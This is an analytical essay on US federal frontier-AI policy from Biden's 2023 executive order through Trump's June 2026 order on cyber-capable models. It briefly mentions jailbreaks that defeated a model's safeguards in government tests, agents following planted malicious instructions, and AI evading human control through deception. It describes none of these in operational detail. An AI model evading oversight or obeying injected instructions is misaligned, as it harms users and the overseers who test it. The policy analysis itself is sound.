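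Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model fit the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against the dangerous use. This makes sense, because people can bypass or remove such safeguards. But nobody can tell whether a model fits the definition until someone has trained and tested it. Biden wanted reports before that, so he also set a threshold based on how much computing a developer used in training.

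### Who had to report, and what

In section 4.2, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies that were developing a covered model, or had shown that they intended to, had to keep the government informed about three things:

1. **Training.** Companies had to describe current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
2. **Model weights.** They had to say who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them.
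3. **Safety tests.** They had to hand over the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and describe what they had done about any problems. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests of their own on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

The order also required anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

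Section 4.2 of the order required companies to disclose their test results and security measures, but it set no minimum standard for either. It also did not make companies wait for a response before releasing a model, so a developer could report bad results and release the model the next day. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, overstates these requirements at one point, saying that companies had to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights.

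Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for all of this, but he used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for cloud computing. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities. In his message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, he tied these rules to an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

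The Commerce Department was to write the technical thresholds and keep them up to date. Until it did so, Biden's own applied:

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

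### How much computing is 10²⁶ operations?

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For a typical language model, a good estimate of the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

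Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10¹³). Training would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁶, so the company would have to report. With half as much text, it would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, among the largest open-weight models of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

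An Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, can do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, according to Heim and Koessler, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to do 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at Biden's reporting threshold could in theory finish in under 12 days, but real training runs often reach only about 40% of a cluster's maximum speed, and at that rate it would take about a month. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $70 million, based on optimistic assumptions about rental prices and excluding staff and failed experiments.

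The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually much smaller than language models, and the worry about them is more specific. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a biological model trained with that much computation would have exceeded the threshold. At least one did while the order was in force. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations.

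The general threshold covered far fewer models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), written a few weeks after the order was revoked, found no known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some companies may still have had to report, because the requirement also covered planned training.

### Is training compute a good way to pick out dangerous models?

Heim and Koessler make the best case for a compute threshold, which is that regulators should use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of what a model can do should then decide which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the European Union's law on online platforms, which gives extra duties to any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators have good reason to check a platform that large, even though it may be harmless.

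Compute works well as a threshold partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so officials can ask about security before there are any weights to steal. It is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Because computing is expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. A developer also can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

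The threshold's weakness is that compute is only an indirect measure of danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. Each step has exceptions, so some dangerous models can fall below the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a "very imperfect proxy for risk" for this reason, but still supports using it alongside tests of capability. The computer scientist Sara Hooker went further in a 2024 paper, questioning whether compute tracks risk at all and warning that any fixed threshold might soon be obsolete.

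Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's warning about fixed thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Biden's general threshold would not have covered these models, though they are far more capable than anything available in 2023.

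"Most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes training after the initial run. Another user guessed in reply that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, are above 10²⁶. If so, the old threshold would still cover the very largest models but miss many capable ones just below it.

Heim and Koessler had expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability, and they wanted regulators to revise the threshold accordingly. Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to do this, so it could have lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which the EU already uses. But on Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run of that size costs only about $7 million in computing, so a lower threshold would cover many more companies, and regulators would have to keep lowering it.

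Their advice on what to count has held up less well. They recommended measuring only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They noted that later stages typically added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% for the large models they knew of. They accepted that this later work could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, but thought it impractical to measure again after every change.

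Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show how much this stage matters. Three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pre-training than its o3 model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic ran the tests with different settings for different models. Still, a regulator who looked only at pre-training would have ranked the two OpenAI models in the wrong order.

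Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks like a poor one for 2026, and compute alone looks like a worse guide than it did in 2023. Trump's June 2026 order uses a test of cyber capabilities instead. This test measures the danger much more directly, but it requires a finished or nearly finished model, which someone could already have stolen by then. Nobody has yet found another measure that is available as early as compute and as easy to check.

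### What agencies had done by January 2025

The White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks under the order, all on time. Many were reports, plans and guidance. In March 2024, the budget office issued binding rules for the government's own AI. The rules gave agencies until December to put safeguards on uses that affected people's rights or safety, or stop those uses. The Department of Homeland Security set up the AI safety advisory board that Biden had asked for, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among its members. A Commerce Department office studied open-weight models and recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor them but not restrict them for now.

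Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies about new models and their safety tests. The department did not publish the answers, so outsiders can't tell how much it learned. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter. The rule kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the department estimated that it would affect no more than 15 companies. When Biden left office, the department had not finalized this rule or the one it had proposed for cloud companies in January 2024.

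Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Biden had directed to write guidance on testing. The institute had no power to demand access to a model or to stop a release. Congress provided only $10 million for it in 2024, while Britain had started its own institute with £100 million.

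On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies would give it access to major new models before and after release, and would research risks and ways to reduce them with it. The agreements did not depend on the Defense Production Act, so they did not end when Biden's order was revoked.

The institute and its British counterpart first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. They found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. They published their findings four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October. They tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way and published the results that December, also after its release. Both companies gave government experts early access, but the findings came out too late for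 the public to use them in deciding whether a release was wise.

The 2023 order required a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. He made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. He also told it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons and acting autonomously. The National Security Agency would run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks. Biden also told intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI companies as a priority.

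The testing remained voluntary for companies, but the memorandum set stricter rules for the government. An accompanying framework banned some military and intelligence uses of AI, including any that would remove humans from a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published an export rule on advanced AI. Most of it concerned chips. It put few limits on sales to 18 close allies, capped sales to most other countries, and kept existing bans for countries such as China. The department also put model weights under export control for the first time. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and those allied countries.

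Officials exempted open-weight models from the rule, judging that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer could therefore need a licence to store its weights on a foreign server but not to publish them. The exemption was consistent with export law, which generally does not cover published information, but it meant the rule protected American companies' secrets better than it protected the public from dangerous models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

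### The objections

Critics said the order stretched the Defense Production Act to regulate an industry without asking Congress. The act is meant to secure supplies, but there was no shortage of AI models in 2023, and most of the companies concerned were building commercial products. Biden tried to answer this objection in the order by saying that the reports would "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which treats safety as part of supply. In March 2024 Republicans on a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the order under the title "White House Overreach on AI".

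The administration had a reasonable defense of its use of the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department had used the act's information-gathering power for decades to survey manufacturers. Presidents of both parties had also applied the act well beyond weapons, Trump to ventilators in 2020 and Biden to baby formula in 2022. The demand for continuing reports on the safety of a commercial product was new. It went further than a survey of shipyards but fell far short of telling a company what it may sell, and a court might well have upheld it.

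NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the whole order, arguing that so much new regulation would keep start-ups out of the market and expand federal power over innovation. This criticism fits section 4.2 poorly, because that section covered at most a handful of very rich companies. It applies better to the rest of the order, where Biden told dozens of agencies to consider new rules or guidance on matters from housing to health care.

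The export rule met separate opposition. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, said that the outgoing administration had drafted the rule in secret and that it would drive customers to foreign competitors. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members as close allies and capped sales to others.

Another criticism is that the order did too little. It made companies report test results but gave the government no new power to act on a bad one. If officials had learned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they could have used only the tools they already had, such as persuasion. Biden's defenders could answer that existing law allowed nothing stronger, and that a government has to know what companies are building before it can write sensible rules. But Biden needed Congress to pass those rules, and it did not.

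The order's survival therefore depended on who won the next election. Trump promised at a rally in December 2023 to cancel it, and Republicans called it "dangerous" in their July 2024 platform and said it hindered innovation. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the tasks in his June 2026 order are similar to those in Biden's. California's legislators also used Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the AI safety act they passed in 2025.

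## What did Trump change on returning to office in 2025?

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with dozens of other orders and memos. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy, and gives no separate reason for dropping the rules on AI. Because part of Biden's order relied on emergency powers, Trump also reported the revocation to Congress in a letter of 17 March, which appears in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

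Trump gave his reasons on 23 January in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that American AI had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not contain the word "safety" or distinguish frontier models from other kinds of AI.

Revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it, so Trump told his advisers to review every policy and rule that had followed from the order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Trump also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

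### What ended and what survived

Developers' duty to report to the government ended immediately because no permanent rule was in place. After that, most of what federal officials knew about an unreleased model was what its developer chose to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their testing agreements, but other developers, such as Meta and xAI, had none at the time.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the January 2025 export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. The decision also ended the new control on exporting the weights of powerful closed models.

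On 3 April, the budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI with rules that put more weight on adopting it quickly. Agencies that use AI in decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety must still test it first, assess its impact, keep a person overseeing it, and stop using it if it falls short.

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but narrowed its job. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to check foreign AI systems for back doors and covert influence, and to oppose burdensome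 regulation of American technology abroad. Its new duties no longer included harm to individual rights, which the institute had listed among its concerns in 2024.

CAISI changed less than its new name suggests. It continued testing, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks. This was a safety finding, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

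### The administration's reasons

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the new policy at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that some safety concerns would remain, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. The United States declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

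Vance's most interesting argument was that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. That is a fair question about the 2023 commitments, since the leading developers had helped to shape them. But the answer doesn't show whether a particular rule is good, because a rule may suit a large company and still prevent harm.

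Trump spoke at more length on 23 July 2025, at an event in Washington about winning the AI race. He compared the industry to a "beautiful baby" that had to grow, and warned against stopping it with "foolish rules". He still allowed for rules, but said they had to be smart. He also asked for one federal standard, arguing that otherwise the most restrictive state would in effect govern everyone. He then signed three orders, none of which dealt with dangerous capabilities. They sped up permits for data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and barred agencies from buying language models with a built-in ideological slant.

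### Safety in the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, contains more about safety than either speech. Its main passages on dangerous models are in the third part, on diplomacy and security. Summaries often miss the plan's safety content. Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, for instance, describes a plan organised around innovation and infrastructure.

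Trump's advisers wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks" in the near future, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the developers, and agencies to recruit researchers who could keep the tests current. Biden had listed much the same dangers in his definition of a dual-use model, but he also included models that evade human control.

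The advisers came closer to that subject in a passage on research. They acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood", so that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer or predict what it will do next. They proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on three problems:

- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer
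- control, or keeping a model's behaviour within limits that people set
- robustness, or making a model hold up when someone tries to trick it

Researchers who worry about loss of control want all of this work. The advisers gave a more practical reason for it, that the armed forces cannot rely on a system in life-and-death situations if nobody can predict its behaviour. The plan does not name loss of control as a risk.

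The AI Action Plan's strictest safeguard applies to biology laboratories. Any institution that takes federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on signed assurances. Biden's order had also called for DNA screening to address the same danger. Screening works whichever AI model a would-be attacker uses, including an open-weight one.

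The plan does not require AI developers to test their models, report on them or delay their release. It endorses open-weight models and recommends deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. The plan also includes safety proposals, so it is not pure deregulation, but those proposals depended on agencies finding the money and companies agreeing to cooperate. Most of the plan's proposals came without a budget or a deadline. The administration did not make pre-release testing a priority until 2026.

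### The December 2025 order on state laws

The action plan also proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving them free to pass "prudent" ones. Some Republicans in Congress wanted to go further. A group of senators tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a 2025 budget bill (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*), but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

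On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. At the signing he said that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

A president cannot repeal a state law. Federal law can preempt one, meaning override it, but normally only if Congress has passed a statute that does so or has given an agency the power to do so. Trump therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several indirect ways, which the White House set out in the order:

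| What the order required | Deadline | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | The department set it up on 9 January, and later backed two lawsuits by xAI |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | The department had not published it by May |
| Limits on broadband money for states on the list | 11 March 2026 | States were still waiting for the guidance on 30 September |
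| A Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | The proceeding had stalled as of May |
| A Federal Trade Commission statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | The commission proposed one on 1 July |
| A proposal for Congress | None | The White House released a framework on 20 March, but Congress had passed no statute by late November |

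The Justice Department's task force has the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi told staff it would argue that such laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

The Justice Department's first case concerned a 2024 Colorado law on AI systems that weigh heavily in decisions about jobs, education or health care. The law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and businesses using the systems to assess their impact every year. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change the output of its model Grok (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit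 two weeks later, arguing instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

It is unclear whether the new task force was behind this. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's statement did not mention the task force and that its complaint ignored the law's effects on other states, one of the order's main concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law, which is accurate only if joining xAI's lawsuit is not counted.

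No court ruled on Colorado's law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, focused mainly on notifying people. The lawsuit may have sped this up, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original law on the day he signed it, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That seems to conflict with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. The order's exemptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI apply only to the proposal to Congress and do not bind the task force.

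Neither case concerned a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities. In November the Justice Department set up a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Broadband money and the missing disclosure standard

Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 with $42.45 billion. About $21 billion will remain after states have paid for their planned networks, partly because the administration cut construction costs. States had hoped to spend the remainder on uses such as job training and remote medical care. The order would deny that money to any state with an "onerous" AI law, as far as federal law permits.

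By September, officials still had not said which states that meant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). At the end of that month, a group of six senators that included Republicans, Democrats and one independent complained about the delay. New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million at stake (Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A threat like this can work even if no one carries it out, because a legislature that doesn't know what counts as onerous may avoid passing laws that might qualify.

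There is some evidence that the threat to states' broadband funding discouraged them from passing AI laws. Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, against 121 by the same date in 2025, but only 29 states had passed one, down from 39. The new laws also focused more on child safety and data centres, both of which Trump had exempted. The amount of funding each state could lose doesn't explain much, though. States that had passed AI laws had less at stake on average than those that hadn't, $742 million against $921 million, as you would expect if the threat had worked. But Brennen calculates that the comparison would reverse as soon as California passed a law, as everyone expected it to.

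The order's disclosure standard matters most for frontier safety because it could have created a federal duty to report on AI models. Trump told the Federal Communications Commission only to consider such a standard, starting within 90 days of the Commerce Department publishing its list, so the commission has no deadline until the list is published. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described both the list and the standard as stalled in spring 2026.

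The Federal Trade Commission got further with a roundabout argument. Federal law forbids companies to deceive customers. The FTC argued that a state that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers is making it deceive people, so federal law overrides the state's. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its example, seven weeks after Polis had signed the replacement.

The argument works only if a state law requires false answers, and a rule requiring reasonable care in hiring or lending probably does not. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objected that the commission has no power to override state laws that Congress has left alone, and that officials would have to judge which AI answers are accurate enough.

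### The argument over a national standard

In the order, Trump argued that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford a large legal department, and that some states in effect regulate people outside their borders. The second argument is strongest for frontier models, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. A California rule on how to train or test it therefore affects customers in Texas, who had no vote on it. There are also respectable precedents for limiting state regulation, since Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes and limits their power over emissions from new cars.

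But Congress made those decisions, while Trump was seeking the same uniformity through lawsuits and executive orders. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* identifies this as the crucial difference. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that a president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them.

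The patchwork of state laws is also less of a problem for frontier models than for, say, hiring software. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws that all cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois borrowed parts of its law from the other two. A developer that meets the strictest version of each requirement probably meets most of what all three laws require.

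Critics mainly complain that Trump set out to remove state rules before a federal rule existed to replace them. He more or less said so in the order, telling agencies to "check" the worst state laws "until such a national standard exists". When he signed it, three weeks before California's frontier law took effect, no federal law required developers to disclose anything about the safety of their most powerful models. The three frontier laws still stand, so the complaint describes his aim better than the result. In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reports that they also wanted Congress to stop federal action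 from overriding state laws.

Congress has looked for a compromise. A draft House bill of June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would restrict states from adding duties for developers, but only in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

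After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a minimum standard that would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That would address the complaint about removing protections, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

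## What does Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models do?

On 2 June 2026, while Congress argued over state laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed security agencies to design a federal scheme for examining the most capable models. The scheme would let developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it. It is officially voluntary and centres on a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The administration has kept most of the scheme's rules secret.

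### Why the White House moved

Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, could find and exploit flaws in software, so in April 2026 the company released it only to selected partners, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs about the danger.

Banks had reason to listen, because if attackers know about a flaw and the software's maker does not, no patch exists. Finding such flaws has usually taken skilled people a long time, which limits how many attackers can do it. A model that finds them automatically removes that limit, but it also lets defenders find and fix the same flaws, so who gets the model first matters a great deal. Anthropic gave some defenders access first, and Trump's order later relied on the same idea.

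Mondaq says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the change in White House policy. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had pushed for officials to give security more weight when evaluating models.

### The cancelled signing

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives beside him. Some were already travelling to Washington when he called off the signing, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

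Trump had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI, since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) reports, citing Politico, that all three men opposed the order and OpenAI supported it.

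Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also relays an explanation from Politico, that the top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Both explanations could be true, though Trump's own words fit the lobbying better. But his longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to urge him to sign.

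Twelve days later he signed a text that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called nearly identical. Gizmodo had published the leaked draft, and the main difference is that the signed version gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of up to 90. Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The signed version also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The draft already contained the identical clause ruling out compulsory licensing, so the signed version did nothing more to address Sacks' fear that the scheme would become mandatory.

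The shorter window was a significant concession to developers. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a 90-day review would have taken between two-fifths and three-quarters of a developer's lead. But a 30-day review gives testers only a third of the time, and the Congressional Research Service warned that it might be too short to identify some risks.

### What the order tells agencies to do

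Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems. He also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate. He told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

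Section 3, on frontier models, calls for a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including Cairncross and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement.

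There are good practical reasons to classify such a test. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of what the NSA finds dangerous would interest attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense. Developers have to ask whether a model is covered under Trump's order, whereas they could work that out for themselves with Biden's compute threshold.

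The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids. The order places the 30 days before release to the partners, although many summaries, including EDUCAUSE's, describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so a company that follows every step could wait much longer than 30 days to release its model to ordinary customers.

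The choice of partners may matter more than the 30 days. A bank or security firm with early access can repair its own systems and learn to use the model while its competitors wait. Trump told officials and developers to "collaborate" on the selection, but the order contains no selection criteria and no way to settle a disagreement.

Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days later.

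### The clearinghouse and CAISI

If several companies use powerful models to scan the same widely used program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and its maintainers may get more reports than they can handle. Trump therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

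The Treasury was a surprising choice to lead the clearinghouse, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology usually do this work. An industry source told Axios that the Treasury's expertise in the area was unclear. The worry about banks and Bessent's interest in the subject probably explain the choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

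The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, 12 days after the deadline. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says the White House announced that GOLD EAGLE was already receiving reports of flaws but did not name the companies involved or publish their terms. GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official admitted at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the protection to 11 December.

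The order gives no role of its own to CAISI, the office that already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists CAISI's parent, the standards institute, only as one of the bodies to consult. About a week after the signing, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do CAISI's job, and OpenAI and other companies spoke to the administration about preserving the office's power.

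That change could reduce what the public learns even if the testing improves. The NSA can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work, most of which is unavailable to a civilian standards office. But CAISI used to share findings with outside researchers, and analysts told the newspaper this would probably stop if security agencies took more control.

### One model's path through the process

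Suppose an American company has almost finished a model and hopes to launch it on 1 December, keeping the weights private. In early October it asks the government whether the model is covered. Officials run the classified benchmark, find that the model can break into well-defended test networks, and tell the company that the model is over the threshold. If the model had scored below the threshold, the company could have released it the next day under the order.

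The company gives the government access on 12 October. The next steps depend on a framework that officials finished at the start of August but have not published. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework said that the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, while officials from several agencies examine it. They said employees' access is also limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff, who might otherwise use the model for their daily work.

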